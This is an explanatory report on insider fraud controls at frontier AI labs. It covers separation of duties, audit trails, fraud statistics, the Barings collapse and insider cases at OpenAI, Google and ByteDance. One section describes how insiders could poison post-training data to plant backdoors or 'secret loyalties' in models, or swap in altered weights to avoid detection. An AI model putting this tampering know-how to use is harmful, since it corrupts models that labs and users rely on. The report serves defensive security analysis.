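# Insider fraud controls at AI labs: separation of duties, dual authorisation and audit trails

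## What could a dishonest employee do at an AI lab?

Insider fraud controls are the rules, divisions of work and records that an organisation uses to stop its own staff from abusing a position of trust. Most were first developed for handling money. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice does not also release the payment, and a ledger records both steps. People who work on AI security now want to know whether the same controls can protect AI models and the records that companies use to decide whether a model is safe. The question arises mainly at frontier AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. At each lab, some staff can start a training run, open the files that hold a model, or write and sign the test results that clear it for release.

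### From raw data to a released model

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a model as a network of simple processing units, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between them. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's safeguards, because the filters and monitoring are in separate software.

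Staff and contractors start building a model by collecting text, images and code, removing duplicates and harmful material, and writing the filters that determine what the model will learn from. Any of them may be able to add material or let it through the filters.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers launch the run, change its code and settings, and restart it when it fails. During the run, the system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different moments of training. Late checkpoints are close to the finished product, and storage administrators may be able to access every checkpoint.

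In post-training, developers make this raw model useful by training it on smaller sets of examples and rewarding good answers. Most of this data comes from private sources. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that an attacker therefore usually needs inside access to tamper with it, and they suspect that labs vet it less strictly than the public data used earlier in training.

Developers alternate post-training with tests until the results satisfy them. Some of the tests are safety evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack. The staff who run an evaluation choose the questions and the checkpoint, and they write up the scores. The results inform the safety sign-off, a decision in which a named person or body records that the lab may train the model further, use it internally or release it. The *International AI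 Safety Report* does not list sign-off as a separate stage of development. Sign-off can happen at several points, since a lab may want one decision before its own staff start using a model and another before the public does.

Deployment means connecting the model to a product or to the lab's internal tools. Engineers load a weights file onto the servers and configure the filters around it. Other staff then watch how people use the system and issue updates.

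Few of these people need the weights file. The US research organisation RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights. Staff can send questions through an interface that returns only answers. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how closely labs follow this practice. The *International AI Safety Report* found that the public and policymakers know little about how labs build, test and deploy their most advanced models, especially those kept inside the company.

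### Who is an insider, and what is fraud?

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors and executives. Some specialists define the term more narrowly. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) reserve it for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and they point out that everyone is an insider under the British authorities' broader 2023 definition. The broad sense is more useful for designing controls, because a control has to be in place before anyone knows who will be dishonest.

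Insider fraud is the deliberate abuse of a position of trust to take, misuse or alter an asset or to falsify a record. Fraud investigators often define it more narrowly. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), formally limits occupational fraud to people who use their jobs for "personal enrichment". That would exclude an engineer who damages a model in anger and gains nothing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, uses a definition closer to what a lab needs. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) defines fraud as obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, and the types it lists include false non-financial reports and the theft or unauthorised use of an asset.

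A mistake is not fraud. An evaluator who accidentally tests the wrong checkpoint and reports the result in good faith has made an error that the lab needs to find, but has not deceived anyone. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also separates accidents and negligence from intentional harm. But GAO counts a misrepresentation as wilful if the person knew it was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly did not care. A manager who suspects that a test result is wrong, deliberately avoids checking, and signs anyway could therefore be committing fraud. A court ultimately decides whether a particular act is fraud.

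Misuse of a lab's resources starts to look like fraud when an employee disguises it, such as by labelling a hobby project on the lab's chips as an approved experiment. If the employee runs the same project openly, auditors call it waste or abuse.

Whistleblowing is harder to distinguish from harmful insider acts, at least in a computer log. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, such as a board member or a regulator, and may take documents that the company wants to keep private. Martin and Mercer list leaking as a harmful insider act, and some leaks are harmful. But an organisation that scares people out of reporting problems loses its best way of detecting fraud. Tips uncovered 43% of the 2,402 frauds in the ACFE survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

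Open dissent should give no difficulty. A researcher who argues against a release, refuses to sign, or resigns in protest has concealed nothing.

### Four kinds of act

Most obviously, a dishonest employee could steal a model's weights. An engineer who manages checkpoint storage, for example, could copy a finished model to a private server and offer it to a competitor, who would avoid most of the cost of development. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The buyer would also need the architecture (the layout of the network), but RAND judged that harder to keep secret than the weights. The lab's main advantage is that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes an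 unauthorised copy easier to notice.

An insider can also use the model without permission instead of stealing the file. A researcher with access to an unreleased model might set it to work overnight finding weaknesses in a bank's software, then sell the results. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) raises more serious possibilities, including that people inside AI companies could use advanced internal models for bioweapons development or large-scale cyberattacks. ACFE and GAO both group misuse of an asset with theft of it, but a lab that monitors only for large outgoing files would miss the misuse.

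An employee could also secretly alter a model or a training run. For example, an engineer bitter about a missed promotion might add examples to a post-training dataset so that the finished model writes flawed code for one customer. Banerjee and Aarne divide such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The simpler kind of subversion is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. The more ambitious kind is a secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. They consider backdoors feasible already, but judged that sophisticated secret loyalties were beyond the models they assessed, though models might develop the necessary capabilities in the near future. They rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt an attack of this sort, and less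 likely than foreign states, though the two groups overlap when a state recruits an employee.

Both senior and junior employees could do this. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives, but also about junior researchers, who have hands-on access to training pipelines, data and weights and attract less attention. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden tampering with AI, notes that an insider can poison training data or steal weights without the elaborate break-in an outsider would need.

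An employee could falsify records about a model without changing the model itself. A team leader with a launch date to meet might report that a safety evaluation ran on the final model when it ran on an earlier checkpoint. Whoever signs off the release would then do so in good faith, believing the final model had been tested.

One person may well do more than one of these things. For example, someone who has altered a training run has an obvious reason to falsify its record, and many of the controls below target that concealment.

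### Pressure, opportunity and rationalisation

The standard account of why trusted people commit fraud comes from Donald Cressey, an American criminologist who studied embezzlers and published *Other People's Money* in 1953. *The Fraud Triangle*, published by AGA, an association of US government accountants, quotes his hypothesis. Trusted people violate that trust when they believe they have a financial problem they cannot share, see that abusing their position could secretly solve it, and can describe the act to themselves in a way that lets them still think of themselves as trustworthy. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Fraud Triangle*, Steve Albrecht later coined the term "fraud triangle" for three conditions that come together in a fraud: perceived pressure, perceived opportunity and some way to rationalise the act. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *The "Fraud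 Triangle"* gives a gambling problem as a common pressure and "They will never miss the funds" as a typical rationalisation.

Cressey's triangle was meant to explain embezzlement, and two of its corners, pressure and rationalisation, need broadening to fit an AI lab. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) names financial pressure as one way an insider might become compromised, but it also lists foreign recruitment and ideological motives, and Banerjee and Aarne add personal grievance. Someone who acts from conviction may have no secret debt and may feel no need for an excuse. When the fraud concerns a safety record, the pressure could come from the employer. Among the behavioural warning signs that ACFE tracks in ordinary fraud, excessive pressure from within the organisation was associated with the highest median loss, $532,000. This is a correlation among detected frauds, but it fits the case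 of the team leader with the launch date.

The concept of opportunity applies to AI labs with little change, and most controls against insider fraud act on it. An employer can rarely see an employee's debts or grudges and has little influence over how people justify fraud to themselves, but it can decide who can open a file. ACFE's investigators traced more than half of their cases to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones. The opportunity that matters is the one the insider perceives. The Minnesota auditor describes a person who notices a weakness, believes that nobody will notice missing money, and starts by taking a small amount. A good chance of getting caught therefore reduces the opportunity even when the act remains possible.

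### Controls that prevent, detect and correct

Auditors sort controls by when they work. A preventive control stops an unwanted event before it happens, and a detective control discovers it afterwards. Corrective action then repairs the damage or closes the gap that allowed it. Information security uses the same scheme. ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of 93 security controls, labels each one preventive, detective or corrective, according to the software company Splunk. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first because it generally makes the most cost-efficient use of resources, and warns that detection is effective only if correction follows quickly. A lab that finds a tampered model can restore a clean checkpoint if it has one, but it cannot call back a stolen copy of the weights.

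The main preventive control is separation of duties, also called segregation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal a fraud. In GAO's version, different people authorise a transaction, record it, review it and handle the asset. Dual authorisation requires a second person to approve an action; Anthropic calls its version two-party control. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems where a lab keeps its model weights, so a file that large takes longer to steal.

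Detection depends on records such as an audit trail, which shows who did what and when in enough detail to reconstruct events. A dishonest insider may try to edit the trail, so some organisations keep a tamper-evident log, which lets them detect later changes or deletions. These logs usually use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Hashes also help to protect the model. Banerjee and Aarne think crude interference with the weights would show up in a comparison with saved checkpoints and their error scores, but they worry that an attacker could swap in an entirely different model, so they recommend fingerprinting and signing the weights at each stage of development.

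Teams too small to divide a task can use a compensating control instead, such as later review by someone outside the team. This is usually weaker, because the review happens after the event.

Collusion and management override can defeat nearly all of these controls. Collusion is two or more people acting together to get round a control that assumes they are independent. (CISA uses "collusive" more narrowly, for insiders who work with someone outside.) Management override is a senior person using their authority to set a control aside. An override need not be dishonest, but GAO treats it as a possible sign of fraud and a source of extra risk. Honest and dishonest overrides can be hard to tell apart at an AI lab because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls and can justify unusual access as a business need.

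## How do companies stop employees from stealing money or falsifying accounts, and how well does it work?

Accountants assume that any employee might be dishonest, so they try to arrange the work so that a dishonest employee would need help to commit fraud. They assign four duties to different people. Authorising means deciding that a transaction should happen, such as approving a purchase. Custody means controlling an asset, for example by holding the key to a warehouse or the login that releases money from a bank account. Recording means entering the transaction in the books. Reconciling means comparing the books with evidence that the bookkeeper did not produce, such as a statement sent directly by the bank.

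If an employee steals money but cannot alter the accounts, the money will no longer match the records. Companies find this mismatch by reconciling the two, so the reconciliation must be done by someone who could not have caused it.

### Paying a fake supplier

Suppose a small company lets its office manager handle every step of paying suppliers. She adds "Northgate Consulting" to the list of approved suppliers and gives her own bank account number. She types an invoice for $9,000, approves it, releases the payment and enters it in the ledger as consulting fees. At the end of the month she compares the ledger with the bank statement, and they match because she recorded the $9,000 that left the account. An outsider looking through the file would find an approved supplier, an invoice, a signature and a reconciled account, and the only sign of a problem would be that one person produced them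 all.

Now suppose the company divides the work among four people. A department head approves purchases, a bookkeeper records invoices, a treasury clerk releases the money, and an accountant on another team reconciles the accounts. Who catches a fraud depends on which duty the dishonest person has.

| Duty of the dishonest employee | What they can try | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | Approve an invoice from a supplier that does not exist | The bookkeeper, who finds no order or delivery record to go with it |
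| Holding the asset | Send money to their own account | The accountant, who finds a payment on the bank statement that is missing from the ledger |
| Recording | Enter a fake invoice and wait for the company to pay it | The department head, who never ordered anything |
| Reconciling | Overlook a discrepancy | Nobody, but there is no theft to hide unless someone else is stealing |

In the bookkeeper's check, called a three-way match, the company pays only if the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice agree. This works well for goods, because a warehouse worker has to sign for them, but less well for services such as consulting. The department head who ordered the work may be the only person who knows whether it was done, and a bank reconciliation would not reveal a false invoice, because the payment matches the ledger entry. A careful company therefore has someone other than the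 department head add suppliers to the list, after checking that each one has a real address and a bank account that does not belong to an employee.

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) describes a fraud at a US credit union. A vice president created fake invoices on his work laptop to justify cash advances on his company card. He then drew up a fake contract with his wife's company and wired the company money for services it never provided.

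ACFE's category of billing schemes includes the use of fake suppliers and personal purchases that an employee charges to the company. Billing schemes appeared in 21% of the cases in its 2026 survey, with a median loss of $90,000 and a median duration of 14 months. They were more common at organisations with fewer than 100 employees (28% of cases) than at larger ones (18%). Small teams' difficulty in dividing duties could explain the difference, though the survey did not test this.

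### Barings Bank

In 1995, Nick Leeson caused the collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank more than two centuries old. He was general manager and head trader of a subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. Banks normally separate the front office, which makes trades, from the back office, which confirms each trade with the exchange, records it and settles the money owed. Leeson's superiors let him run both, as The Independent reported in its account of the official inquiry.

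Head office in London believed that Leeson's business carried little risk. He was supposed to be doing what Barings called switching, which meant buying contracts on one exchange and selling matching contracts on another to profit from small price differences. Losses on one side should roughly cancel gains on the other. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that uses the inquiry's figures, lists the supposedly matched positions that Leeson reported beside his actual ones, which were unauthorised trades in an error account. Such an account normally holds mistaken trades briefly until staff correct them. Leeson used his, numbered 88888, to hide his losses, and he also managed the staff who would ordinarily have questioned it.

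The losses still left a trail, because a futures exchange requires traders to deposit cash, called margin, and to pay in more when their positions lose money. Leeson had to get that cash from the rest of the bank. According to BTW Media, the decisive failures included incomplete independent reconciliation and Barings' funding of growing margin payments without adequate proof of the positions behind them. Someone in London would probably have exposed Leeson by reconciling the cash going out with the positions he reported and then checking those positions with the exchange, which did not depend on anyone in Singapore being honest.

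The bank's internal auditors examined the Singapore office in July 1994. They found no unauthorised trades, but warned that Leeson, as both trader and back-office manager, could make transactions and then adjust them himself. Managers ignored the warning, according to *Case Study* by Pirani, a risk-management software company.

By the end of 1994 the hidden losses had passed £200 million. According to The Independent, Barings could still have survived at that stage, though it would have been expensive and publicly humiliating. In January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, Japanese markets fell, and the losses grew to more than £800 million, exceeding the bank's capital. Administrators took over on 26 February, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). A court in Singapore later sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in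 prison.

According to Finance Train's *Barings Bank*, the inquiry found a serious failure of controls and "managerial confusion" within Barings. The external auditors and regulators had also missed the losses. Several managers told the inquiry they were unsure who was responsible for the Singapore office. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* quotes the inquiry's conclusion about October 1993 to the end of 1994: "No one in management accepts responsibility for Leeson's activities".

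### COSO and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Dividing duties achieves little unless someone is responsible for keeping them divided. The most widely used guide to overseeing controls is the internal control framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five American accounting and finance associations. COSO published it in 1992 and revised it in 2013, and GAO's standards for federal agencies follow the same structure.

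The framework has five components. The control environment covers the organisation's values, its lines of authority and whether its leaders take controls seriously. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, including fraud. Control activities are the specific checks, such as separation of duties and the three-way match. Information and communication means people get the facts they need for those checks and can report problems upwards. Monitoring means testing whether the controls still work and fixing those that do not. Barings had some monitoring, since its auditors spotted Leeson's double role, but no manager acted on the finding.

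COSO's framework is voluntary, but the US Congress made some internal controls compulsory in 2002 when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities. The section on law covers which AI labs it applies to.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. Each certifies that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue or misleading statement of material fact, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also confirm that they are responsible for the company's controls and have recently evaluated them. They certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses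 in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, that involves managers or other staff with a significant role in them.

Section 404 requires management to publish a yearly assessment of whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective. Most companies use COSO's framework to make this assessment. Management cannot call the controls effective if it finds a material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go uncorrected. The outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls, except at smaller public companies.

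These rules make it much harder for executives to claim, as Barings managers did, that a control was someone else's responsibility. But a chief executive whose staff have deceived them can unknowingly sign a false certificate, and one who is running the fraud will knowingly sign it.

### What fraud investigators find

The largest regular source of evidence on workplace fraud is a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). In 2025 ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. The median loss was $104,000, but a few very large frauds raised the average to $1,457,000. The typical fraud had run for 12 months when someone discovered it.

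Theft or misuse of assets occurred in 90% of the cases, with a median loss of $100,000. Falsified financial statements occurred in only 6%, but they involved a median of $1 million and lasted 24 months. The two amounts are not quite comparable because ACFE measures false statements by the size of the misstatement, which may differ from the actual loss.

Frauds by owners and executives cost a median of $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

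After tips, frauds were most often detected by internal audit (15% of cases) and management review (13%). ACFE asked examiners which weakness contributed most to each fraud. They cited a lack of controls in 33% of cases, the override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. This suggests that many organisations could gain from adopting basic controls, but that having them is not enough, since they can be overridden. These figures rely on examiners' judgement after the fraud, when a missing control is easy to see.

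ACFE also compared victims with and without each of 18 controls, and every control was associated with a lower median loss. Where managers routinely reviewed accounts and processes, the median loss was $84,000, against $186,000 elsewhere. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that had surprise audits and 16 months at those that did not. Two of the controls resemble Sarbanes-Oxley requirements. Organisations whose management certified the financial statements lost a median of $100,000, against $148,000 for the rest, and those with an external audit of their financial reporting controls lost $100,000, against $150,000.

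These gaps don't show how much the controls themselves reduce losses. A code of conduct was associated with a 50% lower median loss, about the same as surprise audits, but it seems unlikely that a document can do as much as an unannounced inspection. Organisations that write one probably also differ in other ways. Size is a likely difference. Only 24% of victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a fraud hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones, and the smaller organisations suffered a different mix of frauds.

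The survey also covers only organisations where a fraud was discovered, so it cannot show how often controls succeed. If a control prevents fraud completely, there is no case to count. A control that finds many small frauds early adds small cases to the sample, which lowers the median loss even if large frauds continue. The survey gives no direct estimate for separation of duties, which is not among the 18 controls.

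### Thirty-two months

The study by Cummings and colleagues covers far fewer cases but in more detail. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, examined 80 frauds from 2005 onwards, mostly against financial companies. They used US Secret Service files, court records and interviews with investigators. Insiders committed 67 of the frauds, and outsiders committed the other 13, which served as an informal comparison.

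In the 47 cases with usable dates, the insiders had worked for their employer for an average of more than five years before the fraud began, and it then took an average of almost 32 months for anyone to detect it. That is much longer than ACFE's median of 12 months, partly because very long frauds raise an average more than a median. In addition, nearly all the Secret Service cases ended in convictions, and the researchers warn that victims may have pursued only the more serious frauds that far.

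Few of these insiders needed technical skill. Most used systems they already had permission to use, for roughly their intended purpose. Among the non-managers, accountants stood out. There were only six, but their frauds lasted 41 months on average and cost about $472,000 each. Cummings and colleagues remark that accountants were often "the first and last line of defense". One accountant performed so well that her supervisor put her in sole charge of two clients' accounts. She created a fake employee on one client's payroll and paid herself through it for six years, taking more than $100,000. The supervisor, who owned that client business, discovered the missing cash only when preparing to buy a house.

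Audits uncovered 41% of the frauds whose files recorded how they were discovered. Another 39% came to light through customer complaints, suspicious colleagues and other non-technical routes, and only 6% through fraud-monitoring software. Such software has probably improved since 2012, and the researchers acknowledge that even then it may have stopped other frauds before they caused enough damage to reach the Secret Service.

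### How much fraud does nobody find?

Both studies cover only detected fraud. ACFE's examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, but this is professional opinion and does not measure undetected fraud.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how common fraud is by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and about a fifth of large US public companies. Andersen collapsed after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to examine these companies closely, as did journalists and investors hoping to profit from the next scandal. Because nobody had expected this extra scrutiny, it could not have affected whether a company had already committed fraud, only whether the fraud was discovered.

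The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If the two groups were equally dishonest, and if the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then the normal rate of detection is a simple ratio:

detection rate = (share of other companies with an exposed fraud) ÷ (share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud)

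For example, if frauds came to light at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies, ordinary scrutiny would be detecting one fraud in three.

Their best estimate is close to that, with 33% of corporate fraud coming to light in normal times (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). The rate varied with the definition of fraud, from 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 34% for corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 47% for securities fraud lawsuits in general and 52% for enforcement cases by the US securities regulator. The best estimate combines the first two because a change of auditor is most likely to expose accounting problems.

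The 33% estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their frauds. If Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud, the true detection rate would be higher than 33%. Dyck and colleagues looked for signs of this in the years 1998 to 2000, using eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting, and found no evidence of it. They also repeated the comparison for frauds that surfaced from 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The second assumption is surely false, but if some frauds at Andersen's clients stayed hidden, the normal detection rate is even lower than the estimate.

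The sample includes only 21 auditor-exposed frauds, fewer than the confidence interval might suggest. The cases are mostly allegations that companies settled out of court, and corrected accounts do not prove that anyone meant to deceive. More importantly for insider fraud, the study covers companies that mislead their investors, usually with senior managers involved, so it does not show that two-thirds of thefts by staff go undiscovered. There seems to be no comparably careful estimate for staff theft.

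Using the 33% rate, Dyck and colleagues calculate that about 10% of large US public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, and that this cost shareholders $254 billion in 2004. Complying with Sarbanes-Oxley cost companies about $19.9 billion a year. The Act would therefore pay for itself if it cut the share of companies that start a fraud by just one percentage point, but the study does not show whether it did.

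### Collusion

If the bookkeeper and the treasury clerk agree to split the money, they can pay Northgate Consulting almost as easily as the office manager could alone. COSO lists collusion and management override among the inherent limits of any control system.

Two or more people took part in 49% of the frauds in ACFE's survey. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get round controls together. More ambitious frauds may also need more people.

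Cummings and colleagues found much less collusion. It occurred in 13 of their 67 insider cases, and another 14 were unclear. Only one of the 13 involved only co-workers. Usually the partner was an outsider, often someone who bought stolen customer data or used it to withdraw money. Managers seldom needed a knowing accomplice, because they could have subordinates carry out parts of the fraud without realising it. Two people can therefore handle a transaction, as company rules require, while only one of them makes an informed decision.

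Collusion with a real supplier is especially hard to catch. If a buyer accepts a bribe to approve inflated prices, the goods arrive, the invoice matches the order, and the books match the bank records, so the purchase passes every check in the supplier example. To catch the fraud, someone would have to compare the price with what other suppliers charge, or hear about the bribe.

Companies therefore add controls that make a conspiracy harder to keep going. One is to rotate staff between jobs and make them take holidays, so that someone else sees their files. In ACFE's survey, the 27% of victims with such a policy lost a median of $65,000, against $128,000 for the others, though, as before, the policy may not have caused the difference.

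Companies can also make it easy for people to report what they know. Cummings and colleagues cite an earlier study of 23 insider incidents in banking and finance, in which someone else knew about the insider's actions before or during the crime in 85% of cases. In large companies, too, people without a formal policing role detect much of the fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that exposing them depended heavily on employees, the media and industry regulators, and less on investors, auditors and the securities regulator than one might expect. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to inside information or stood to receive a financial reward.

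## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

There are about ten well-known insider incidents at AI companies, compared with the thousands of cases fraud examiners can study at ordinary companies. The evidence for several of them is little more than a short company statement, and a jury has convicted only one of the people involved.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial.

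According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. The company concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, which executives used to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

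ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera at the time, but that cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near it about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The criminal complaint also alleges that he used a workplace software tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and that he left a bag unattended containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device found in the room and work out who had planted it. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed him on the day of his arrest.

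If the allegations are true, the failure was in physical controls. A rule barred Alfozan from the room, but apparently no lock or guard enforced it, and no camera recorded who went in. Tighter limits on access to the weights would not have helped, because executives can reveal a good deal about a model by talking about it.

ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports broader allegations that prosecutors later made in a memo of 18 October, when they argued for keeping Alfozan in jail. They said that he had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he had replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. They also said that a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's family to fly out of the country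 after the arrest. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote in the same memo that he might have wanted to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, or both.

His lawyers offer an innocent explanation for the travel plans. They say he bought the family's one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple meant to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They also say he had lived in the US for 15 years and was weeks away from citizenship (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

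Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (Focal News, 2026) adds that investigators reported finding dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, many of which may contain trade secrets, along with AI-made transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. If so, the recording probably began well before 28 September, which would mean OpenAI took longer to catch it than the two days between installation and discovery suggest.

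OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This does not conflict with the later allegations, because confidential documents and recorded meetings fall outside those categories. But the company made the statement early in the investigation, and a lack of indications does not rule out a theft.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying of the prosecution's case, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence's motion for release said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's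 *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating.

Alfozan must pay half of the bond, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay at home in northern California until his trial, which 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts in January 2027. The day after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

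### The Google engineer who copied chip secrets

The case with the strongest evidence involves Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. He wrote software for the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the networks that connect them and the programs that make thousands of chips work together.

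According to the federal indictment, Ding began copying this material to a personal online account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files. He avoided immediate detection by pasting the contents into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading those instead of the original files. Meanwhile, he did not tell Google that a Chinese start-up had offered him the post of chief technology officer, or that he had founded his own AI company in China in 2023.

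Google nearly caught him in early December 2023, when it noticed that he had uploaded more files while in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any company information in his possession. Google relied on his word until later that month, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. The evidence had been in Google's records for more than a year, but nobody had checked the relevant part.

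The security staff also checked camera footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his office on several days in December, when Ding was in China. Ding had asked the colleague to do it so that he would appear to be at work. The entry system logged the badge scans accurately, but because someone else was using the badge, the log wrongly placed Ding at the office. Ding needed a second person's help to do this, and he apparently got it just by asking, whether or not the colleague knew the reason.

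In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of trade secret theft. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not really secret, since thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but the argument points to a weakness in Google's controls, because one more person reading a document looks normal when thousands can legitimately read it.

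The trade secrets in the case concerned Google's computing infrastructure, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. A competitor could use the designs to build better machines for training its own models, but it would still have to train those models.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, accuses a former intern of altering code in June and July 2024 to sabotage his colleagues' training runs. The intern, a postgraduate student, worked on a research project in its commercial technology team and had access to the code and computing resources the team used to train models. The company says he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

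ByteDance dismissed him in August and confirmed the incident in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. Some posts claimed he had disrupted training on more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. In November 2024 it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to the company, he has repeatedly denied responsibility.

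ByteDance has not explained in detail which control failed. But by its account, one junior person could change code that other people's experiments depended on, and the interference went on for weeks before the company identified a culprit. This kind of sabotage is hard to recognise because training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so a researcher whose run crashes or produces poor results will usually look for a bug before suspecting a colleague. Because the alleged motive was a grievance, an investigator who looked only for signs of financial trouble would probably have missed him.

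### Two changes to Grok's instructions

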